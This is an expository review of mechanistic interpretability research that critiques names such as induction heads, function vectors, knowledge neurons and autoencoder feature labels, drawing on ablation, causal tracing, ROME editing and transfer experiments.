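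"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for its largest models and rates the evidence there as "medium" and correlational. It also describes a rival explanation, that the abrupt change might be the moment when a model first learns to combine its layers, which could produce induction heads and several other mechanisms at once. It warns that the mechanism might change later in training even if the score stays the same.

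Some of this caution disappeared as the claim spread. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the findings carried over to full-scale transformers and that induction heads appeared to contribute strongly to abilities such as arithmetic. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) described the heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two appear together, but added that the theory needed further ablation studies.

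### Function vectors and few-shot learning

Most people who use the term "in-context learning" mean few-shot learning, which is narrower than a falling loss. In few-shot learning, a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", and the model continues the pattern. An induction head that only copies wouldn't help much here, because "small" appears nowhere in the prompt.

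*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads that seem to carry the task a prompt demonstrates. Such a head's average output over many antonym prompts can make the model produce antonyms even when the prompt gives no useful examples. A function vector is the sum of these averages over the most effective heads. On few-shot prompts, the heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head might. But several did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens, so a researcher who had looked only at few-shot prompts could easily have misnamed them induction heads.

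Two sets of heads now had a claim to the same ability. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention in repeated random sequences. They also gave it a function-vector score, for which they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task:

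function-vector score = output for the correct answer when the head has its average activation for the task − output for the correct answer without this change

In one study of 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score were called induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score were called function-vector heads. In seven of the models no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores were related, since in most models the heads in one group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

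This relationship had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the highest-scoring induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then repeated the experiment but left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did serious damage. They measured the damage on 19 tasks they had not used to select the heads.

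On the loss-based score, however, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. The two scores therefore measure different abilities, and much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues comes from calling both "in-context learning". Olsson and colleagues had stated that they meant the loss-based kind, but they also thought it tracked few-shot ability on average.

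The evidence still supports parts of the original claim about induction heads. Small models contain the two-head mechanism, large models contain heads with the same copying behaviour, and induction heads help lower the loss on later tokens, although nobody has shown that they account for most of this effect in large models. The broader reading, that induction heads are the main cause of few-shot learning, does not hold in the larger models that Yin and Steinhardt tested. In their smallest model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally, so a study of small models alone would have missed this.

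Olsson and colleagues originally guessed that large models contain "fuzzy" induction heads, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found such heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial language model. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The matching depends on features for the vowel sound at the end of a line, but the copying works as it does in literal induction. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The usual induction score does not track these heads well because it counts only literal repeats. Knowing the mechanism helped Luger and colleagues more than the score did, because it led them to examine the matching and the copying separately.

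What a head seems to do can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training and found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction. One explanation is that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism, but this doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Another is that the heads combine induction with something else. If so, function-vector heads without much induction should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

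"Function vector" is itself a placeholder. The vector is named for what happens when it is inserted, which is that the model performs the task. This causal effect is better evidence than an attention pattern, but it doesn't explain how a head works out the task from a few examples or how later layers carry it out. Yin and Steinhardt only speculate that function vector heads perform more abstract computations than induction heads.

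### Names from a single task

Researchers have named many other heads while studying narrow tasks. A standard task is indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". To output "Mary", the model has to detect that "John" appears twice and pick the other name. Published analyses of this task divide the heads into groups, such as duplicate-token heads, which respond to the repeated name, and name movers, which copy the right name to the end.

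A head's attention pattern often suggests its name. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews an earlier debate over whether such patterns explain a model's behaviour. A pattern is plausible if it makes sense to a human observer and faithful if it reflects what the model relies on, and it can be either without the other.

Even a name that only describes attention can be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the language model Claude Opus 4.1 runs experiments on the parts of a published circuit and proposes a function for each, to test whether it would reach the same conclusions as human experts. Its conclusion differed for head 2.6 (layer 2, head 6) of Pythia-160M, which a 2024 study of indirect object identification had called a previous-token head.

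Haklay and colleagues checked a previous-token head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. A head with no preference for the previous token would probably do this much less often, so the name has some basis, but a reader would expect a previous-token head to do it nearly all the time. The name matters for other claims too, since induction depends on an earlier head that marks each token with the one before it. A head that does this less than half the time would be unreliable for induction, unless it does so mainly when the marks are needed.

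The same team had similar doubts about "value fetcher" heads. In the task these heads come from, a model reads that the apple is in box C and the cat is in box D, then has to say what box C contains. A large group of heads is named for supposedly retrieving the right object, but several did not do so consistently.

When an automated system of this kind agrees with a published name, its agreement may not be independent evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the heads of the best-known circuit for indirect object identification, with their published roles, without running any experiments. Its accuracy fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with scrambled data, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. Still, a name that is common in the literature may reappear in an automated analysis because the model learned it in training.

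Haklay and colleagues also devised a check that doesn't depend on names. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score how cohesive groups of heads are, from −1 to 1. Across five tasks, the groups in published analyses scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. Heads that share a name therefore tend to be more alike than heads that don't, but the scores are low, and the test can't show whether the shared name is right.

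A name may also be correct for one task and miss most of what a head does elsewhere. Luger and colleagues examined a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had described as computing line width by counting the characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, the head also connected the pieces of long words that the tokenizer had split, and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Even their description of the year behaviour was incomplete. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 this way, but when they tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

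Another head's name was roughly right but too specific. Earlier work had called it an answer-selection head because it helped the model answer multiple-choice questions, but none of the text that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head seemed to match content the model had marked as relevant with places where the model was about to repeat that content. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single function, but they had no description precise enough to test against every example.

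Controlled prompts can also make a head look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of cases, one head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. They found a basis for this in the weights, which make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities. But many of the ordinary passages in which the head was active did not clearly fit the pattern. They concluded that the mechanism was real but only part of what the head does.

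### Quirke's four kinds of evidence

Most names for heads rest on two or three experiments that seem to support one another. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far such a combination can be trusted. He distinguished four questions:

- Necessity: does removing the head damage the behaviour?
- Decodability: can a probe read information about the task from the head's activation?
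- Same-prompt repair: after removing the head, does putting back its original activation in the same prompt restore the behaviour?
- Cross-prompt transfer: does moving the activation into a different prompt make the model perform the computation that the first prompt asked for?

When a head passes the first three tests, it is natural to say that it "selects addition" or "represents the operation". Quirke asked whether such heads also pass the fourth.

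He used instruction-tuned versions of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks came from five families: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers such as odd or even, dates, and clock times. A sixth family, factual recall, served as a control. For each combination of model and family, he set each head's output to zero, looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on that family more than on any other, and collected the best five. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the five heads together clearly affected the target family more than the rest. Two sets also did broader damage, and three failed the test.

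Classifiers using the five chosen heads together identified the task family with 76% to 93% accuracy, and a classifier using a single Llama head distinguished the different questions about numbers with 92% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the heads were special, because random heads from the same layers separated the families as well or better. If almost any head in a layer reveals which task the model is doing, researchers can't use a successful probe to decide which head to name after the task.

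Clock times in Qwen were one of the most favourable cases. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which cut its probability to about 15% of the former value. The largest loss in any other family was 0.486 nats. The leading head was head 0 in layer 0, the model's first layer. Quirke removed it and then restored its activation at only some of the token positions. Restoring it in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% in the answer. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the question, as one would expect if it signals to the rest of the network whether to add or subtract.

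To test that idea, Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt, such as "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?", into a matching subtraction prompt, such as "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?". If the activation carries the operation, the model should shift from 3:00 towards 7:00. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats, which makes that answer about 3.4 times as likely. Without a control, a researcher could have reported that the head transfers addition.

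In the control, the activation came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the prompt receiving it, so there was no change of operation to transfer. The effect was still larger, at 1.338 nats, and the correct answer came first less often, on 50% of prompts instead of 62.5%. Quirke also found that answers with the wrong format or an impossible value became more likely. The activation carried a good deal of general information about the original prompt, and nothing in the results was specific to addition. This fits the head's position in the first layer, where it can read only the tokens and their positions, not the result of any earlier computation.

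Other heads that passed the first three tests also failed the fourth, some of them with no sign of transfer at all:

| Model and task | Layer and head | Damage repaired from the prompt | Effect of transfer, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0, 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8, 11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
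| Llama, comparisons | 6, 4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8, 1 | 0.95 | +0.126 (controls moved similarly) |

A repair above 1 means the score ended slightly higher than before the removal. Restoring the Mistral date head's activation repairs all the damage in the original prompt, but the same kind of activation does almost nothing in another prompt. Quirke suggests that such heads may help maintain the model's processing of a prompt without holding a reusable instruction.

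Qwen's leading arithmetic head shows another way a name can fail. The head isn't specific to arithmetic, although "arithmetic head" would have been an easy name to give it after the first experiment. Removing it spoiled 9.2% of correct arithmetic answers and 10% of the answers in the worst-affected control family, mostly in questions about clock times. It also seems to support the answer rather than determine the calculation, since restoring its activation in the prompt repaired only 2% of the damage, while restoring it in the answer repaired all of it.

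### How much the failed transfers prove

A failed transfer could mean that the method is too weak to detect a transferable state. Quirke therefore tested it where he had reason to think one existed. In Qwen, adding a function vector for a comparison task to a prompt that didn't specify what to do raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. But when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector never changed the answer. The method can supply a missing instruction, but this doesn't show that it could override an existing one, which the attention-head experiments required.

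To test overruling, Quirke trained three tiny transformers, each from a different random starting point, to add and subtract, keeping only the last digit of the result. Only one developed a compact internal state that determined the operation. In that model, adding the right vector raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest control vector. So the method can work when the state exists, at least in a toy model. But Quirke changed the residual stream there, not the output of a single head, and he had no successful example of overruling an instruction through an attention head in a full-sized model.

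Quirke also tested two-step calculations, such as (a + b) × c, because a model might need a portable representation of an operation only when it combines several. In Qwen, a direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished an inner plus from an inner minus, but adding it to the stream never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials switching plus to minus or 32 switching minus to plus. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as 10.9%, but that is well below the 30% he had set in advance as the threshold for a meaningful effect. He got the same result with (a + b) + c. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed for technical reasons, so it isn't evidence either way.

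The study has other limits. Quirke ran the full transfer test, with its controls, in only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task family. Each family had only 25 questions, the models were of similar size, and the earlier experiments on heads lack complete confidence intervals. The transfers also did not test the feed-forward blocks or several heads working together, and the operation may be in either. Quirke therefore claims only that one can find some of the four kinds of evidence without the others, and does not claim that the models have no portable representation of an operation.

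His fourth test also doesn't suit every name. It checks whether an activation carries a computation from one prompt to another, and a head can have a definite job without doing that. An induction head's weights contain the procedure for matching and copying, while its activation contains only the result. Moving that activation into another story would make "Dursley" more likely there but would not make the model search for repeated names. Failing the transfer test therefore counts against the claim that a head's activation stores an instruction such as "add", but not against the claim that the head finds and copies a token. To test the second claim, a researcher has to change the tokens available for the head to find.

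## "Knowledge neurons" and the search for where facts are stored

A language model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" without looking anything up, so something in its weights must make that answer likely. The term "knowledge neuron" came with the theory that the model has knowledge, that it stores each fact in a particular place, and that this place is a handful of neurons. Knowledge neurons were a hypothetical construct from the start, and each part of the theory could turn out to be false.

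Before the term "knowledge neurons" was introduced, Mor Geva and colleagues had proposed that a feed-forward block works like a memory of keys and values. Each neuron in the block has a key, which is a pattern in the block's first set of weights, and a value, which is a second vector. The better the incoming vector matches the key, the more of the value the block adds to the residual stream. (These keys are unrelated to the keys of attention heads.) A fact might then consist of a key that matches "capital of Ireland" and a value that favours "Dublin".

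### How the neurons got their name

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks in sentences. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons of this kind. They gave every neuron an attribution score for every prompt:

score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P(αw) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has a fraction α of that activation, and P′ is the slope of P. The calculation raises the activation from zero to w in small steps and adds up the effects. If the sum is exact, the score equals P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the correct answer would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero.

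A neuron can score highly because it responds to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact, so Dai and colleagues compared about nine phrasings of each fact. They kept neurons that scored above a fifth of the maximum in at least about 70% of the phrasings, and adjusted that percentage until facts had two to five neurons on average. The published average of 4.13 neurons per fact is therefore partly a result of these settings. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Pairs of facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs about different relations.

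Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by a relative 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had average effects of less than 2%. The suppression result is less impressive than it looks, because the fact's neurons were chosen using a score that estimates the effect of silencing them.

Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on sentences from the web. Average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both halves of a fact, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the first half, with a random word blanked out. This shows that the neurons respond to more than the original prompts. But the answer was the missing word only in the first group, so the same difference would appear if the neurons merely helped to output "Dublin" and the model retrieved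 the fact elsewhere.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports a small editing experiment that changed the values of about four neurons per fact to favour a different answer. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons. The paper describes this as a proof of concept.

### From location to storage to editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked the same question about models that generate text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

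1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token position, and let the model carry on.

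The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output recovered only 1.6. When Meng and colleagues restored earlier activations but kept the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state, the earliest layers lost their effect. This suggests that those layers work through the middle feed-forward blocks.

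Causal tracing measures the effects of activations, so it doesn't directly show which weights store a fact. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the middle feed-forward blocks take in a vector that identifies the subject and output facts about it, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. If so, a researcher should be able to change a fact by changing the weights of one such block.

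They built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test this. It treats the block's second weight matrix W as a memory in which W multiplied by a key k gives a value v. To insert a new fact, ROME computes a key k* for the subject and searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the block's keys on ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other associations small.

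Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They also adapted the knowledge-neuron method to GPT-2 XL for comparison:

| Editing method | New answer more likely than the true one | Same, for paraphrases | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
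| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Editing a few neurons had little effect here, while ROME worked almost every time and mostly didn't change what the model said about similar subjects. ROME worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where causal tracing had found the largest effects on average. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

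"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" conjectures that any middle feed-forward block could store any fact equally well. If so, writing a new fact into a block shows that the block can hold it, but not that the old fact was stored there. The paper should therefore have been more cautious about where facts are stored.

### Editing works where tracing finds nothing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and editing one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME at the same layers and calculated how far the edit had worked:

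rewrite score = (new probability of the false answer − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the largest tracing effects were outside layers 4 to 9, the range editing methods usually change, but edits within that range still succeeded.

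ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so it may have left little for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments largely rule this out as the explanation for tracing's weak results. They tried three more editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Much of the variation remained to be explained, but tracing never accounted for more than a further 3.2%. It helped most in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name.

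Hase and colleagues did not dismiss tracing, which had shown that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries information during a run and editing shows where a researcher can best intervene, and one result need not predict the other. This undermines the common practice of checking a claim about location by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Quirke later found a similar separation between kinds of evidence in attention heads. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts and two fairly small models, so the correlation might be stronger elsewhere.

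### The same method finds grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Dai and colleagues' method to sentences that test grammar. BERT had to choose between "those" and "that" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses". The search found two neurons, one for singular words and one for plural. The plural neuron appeared in every pairing of a noun with "these" or "those". Silencing it also lowered the probability of plural words that Niu and colleagues hadn't used in the search, such as "two" and "several".

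By the original standard, the neurons linked to grammar are as well localised as those linked to facts, and they sit in the same upper layers. Yet silencing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was also too weak to change most answers. Even in the worst-affected set of sentences, accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

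Niu and colleagues then tested whether ROME's edits behave like changes of knowledge. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also changed the capital of Canada to Rome. The edited model continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which proves little, since Rome would then be the capital of both countries. But its output also still gave Ottawa as the capital of Canada. This was expected, because Meng and colleagues had already said that an edit works in only one direction. Still, it shows that ROME changes an association between particular words, which is less than the word "knowledge" suggests. Niu and colleagues prefer to say that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns".

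*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a more direct conflict with the original findings. It applied the attribution method to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons in layer 11 for each. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. The study concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. Three of the eight have the same layer and number as neurons that Niu and colleagues found in GPT-2 when searching for masculine agreement, as in "himself", so they are very probably the same neurons.

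The 2021 experiment differed from this one in that Dai and colleagues used BERT and kept only neurons that different phrasings shared, a step meant to remove general-purpose neurons. The attribution score is also computed for one neuron at a time, so it can't predict the effect of silencing 20 together. But the new result shows that a high score alone is poor evidence that a neuron is related to a particular fact.

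### What is now known about recall

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account in three stages. Early attention layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. The next layers then add information about the subject at that position, mainly through their feed-forward blocks, in a stage called enrichment. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the piece needed to answer the question. This account keeps much of what Meng and colleagues proposed, but "enrichment" is what Craver calls a filler term, one that names a step without explaining how it works.

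Hochman and colleagues investigated that stage in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model. Given "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they froze the vectors for "Angela Merkel" after a certain layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the vectors needed no further processing after about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. To find out which of the earlier layers mattered, they replaced some layers' activations with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers.

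Nearly every fact needed several layers. The shortest sequences the search found had about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial word vectors as a step. In Qwen, 79% of these sequences skipped at least one layer, but only 33% did in LLaMA, so the title's "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA. For about four in five facts, the search also found a different sequence that produced the same answer, usually one that was longer and deeper in the network.

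If several layers have to transform a subject's vector before the fact is available, an edit may succeed by changing any necessary step. Hochman and colleagues suggest this explains what Hase and colleagues found. They acknowledge that the model may not use the alternative sequences when it runs without intervention. Their method also treats each layer as a whole, so it can't show what the attention and feed-forward blocks each contribute.

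That division may depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) used causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In the GPT and LLaMA models it highlights, restoring early feed-forward blocks had large effects, as Meng and colleagues would expect. In the Qwen model, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers had more effect. But keeping those attention layers in their corrupted state, as Meng and colleagues had done with feed-forward blocks, changed very little. Choe and colleagues decided that this test was too weak and instead removed the layers' output altogether, which gave results that supported a role for attention. Their explanation is plausible, but two standard tests of the same claim had disagreed.

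*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats recall through feed-forward layers as empirically validated, whereas Hochman and colleagues consider storage and retrieval far from well understood. Both can be right, because there is good evidence that feed-forward weights contribute to recall in many models, but not for how any one fact is distributed across those weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised picture in which a "Michael Jordan" feature becomes active and the weights connected to it add facts about him. It acknowledges that real models spread such features over many neurons (superposition) and that its diagram omits this for simplicity.

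### Which words did the damage

The best defence of the term "knowledge neuron" is that people could show what was wrong with it, whereas lists of instincts rarely led to an experiment that could fail. "Stored" implied that there was a best place to edit a fact, and "knowledge" implied that an edited fact should survive a change of wording. Researchers tested both implications within about three years. They also developed editing methods that others could reuse. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), for example, applied tracing and ROME to a model that isn't a transformer.

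The refutations have had less influence than the name "knowledge neurons". *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) still bases an editing method on the hypothesis that specific neurons store a fact. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls feed-forward layers the primary carriers of factual recall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes locating a behaviour and then intervening on it as an established procedure. Similar names have also spread, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) lists "skill neurons" and "safety neurons" among its predecessors.

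Of the words "neuron", "knowledge" and "stored", "neuron" probably did the least harm, because it names a unit of analysis that researchers can replace when they find a better one. Meng and colleagues had already moved from single neurons to whole weight matrices, and *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues for features instead. "Knowledge" was an overstatement, but it also suggested the tests that showed this. "Stored" was worse because it made a circular argument look sound. Researchers edited a place because they thought the fact was there, then took the success of the edit as proof that it was.

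"Answer-promoting neurons" would have been a more cautious name, and it covers everything Dai and colleagues measured. It would have led just as easily to the suppression and amplification experiments, and someone might have tested grammar sooner because the name isn't limited to facts. Meng and colleagues did use a more cautious term, "factual associations", but it still led to tracing, ROME and the mistake about storage.

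Researchers can also describe a model's recall in terms that make no claim about where facts are stored. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) estimates how well a model recalls scholarly references from the model's size and how well its training data cover the topic. Across 16 models, these two quantities explained about 60% of the variation. This helps predict errors, but it doesn't show where to look for a mechanism or a fact to edit. It also would not have suggested Niu and colleagues' dentist test, which makes sense only if the model is assumed to have some knowledge about toothache.

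## Labels written automatically for autoencoder features

Researchers experimented on induction heads and knowledge neurons before naming them. They can't do this for every feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, because there are too many. One public collection for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers, or about a million in total. Another language model therefore writes the names, and nobody could check them all by hand.

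### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

By spreading each feature over many neurons (superposition), a network can represent more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the model's activations at one place, such as the residual stream after layer 18, and converts them into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds the original activations from that list. If h is the vector of activations and z the longer list,

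z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ keeps every entry of z at zero or above. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The reconstruction ĥ is the constant b_dec plus a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the training objective as

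loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · R(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises lists with too much activity, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of all the activations. Without some constraint like this, the autoencoder could use every entry at once, and no single entry would need to correspond to anything. Many newer autoencoders replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps only the k largest entries (32 or 64, for example) and sets the rest to zero.

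The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and the use of few numbers. Neither term depends on what a feature means, so the resulting features may not match anything people have a word for.

### From strong activations to a label and a score

To label a feature, researchers run the model on a large collection of text and gather the passages where the feature is most active. They give these to a language model and ask for a short description of what the passages have in common. Using only this description, a language model then tries to predict the feature's activations on other text.

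*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation, the language model predicts how active the feature is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use one of the other two.

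*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a typical detection procedure. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated it most strongly, then used that description to classify 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The average accuracy was 0.866 in a model whose own neurons are sparse and 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same loss, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

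Steering tests a label in a different way. If the label is right, amplifying the feature should bring the named topic into the model's output. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, amplified a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and asked for the best way to a nearby grocery store. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

The two tests can disagree because the label comes only from the text that activates the feature, not from what the feature does to the output. The difference seems to matter, since in Anthropic's measurements the effect of removing a feature correlated much better with an estimate based on its influence on the output than with how active it was.

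### A label that looks perfect from the top

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 1,000 passages, 50 of which mention coffee. A feature is active on 40 of those 50 and on 160 of the others. Its 20 strongest activations are all on passages that mention coffee, so a language model given only those passages labels the feature "mentions of coffee". The label fits all 20, but only 40 of the 200 passages that activate the feature, or 20%, mention coffee.

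Whether a detection test exposes the problem depends on how the researcher chooses the active passages. Suppose the test uses ten active and ten silent passages, and the judge calls a passage active whenever it mentions coffee. The judge will be right about nearly all the silent ones, since only 10 of the 800 silent passages mention coffee. Suppose also that the feature is on average ten times as active on coffee passages as on the others.

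| How the researcher picks the ten active passages | Expected number about coffee | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest activations | 10 | 99% |
| In proportion to the strength of activation | 7.1 | 85% |
| At random from all 200 | 2 | 59% |

The same label can score almost perfectly or only a little better than guessing, depending on how passages are sampled. *Sparse Transformer* samples them in proportion to activation strength, which is a reasonable compromise, but a label that fits a fifth of the passages that activate the feature can still score 85% under that rule.

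Real scores show a similar drop. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that scores were significantly lower on random text fragments than on a mixture of random fragments and the most strongly activating ones. The autoencoder's features still scored better than the alternatives tested. A score can therefore compare two methods fairly even when it overstates how well a typical label fits.

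In the example, the 160 weak activations may have little effect on what the model does, because a feature contributes to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. "Mentions of coffee" could then be a good description of the strong activations, as long as whoever uses the label states the threshold above which it holds. Published labels rarely include a threshold, although Anthropic's researchers have acknowledged that a feature's weak activations may have unrelated meanings.

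### Coffee, coffins and tennis

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested Anthropic's claims that autoencoders produce interpretable features and that people can use these features to steer a model. They had no access to Claude's internals, so they worked with Llama 3.1 8B and the public collection of a million features. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

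Ronge and colleagues confirmed the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activation rose as sentences became more closely related to coffee. When they amplified the feature, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model no longer mentioned coffee in a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Amplification also worked for some features with more abstract labels. For example, amplifying a feature for regret and sadness made the model continue a cheerful opening about summer in a sorrowful tone.

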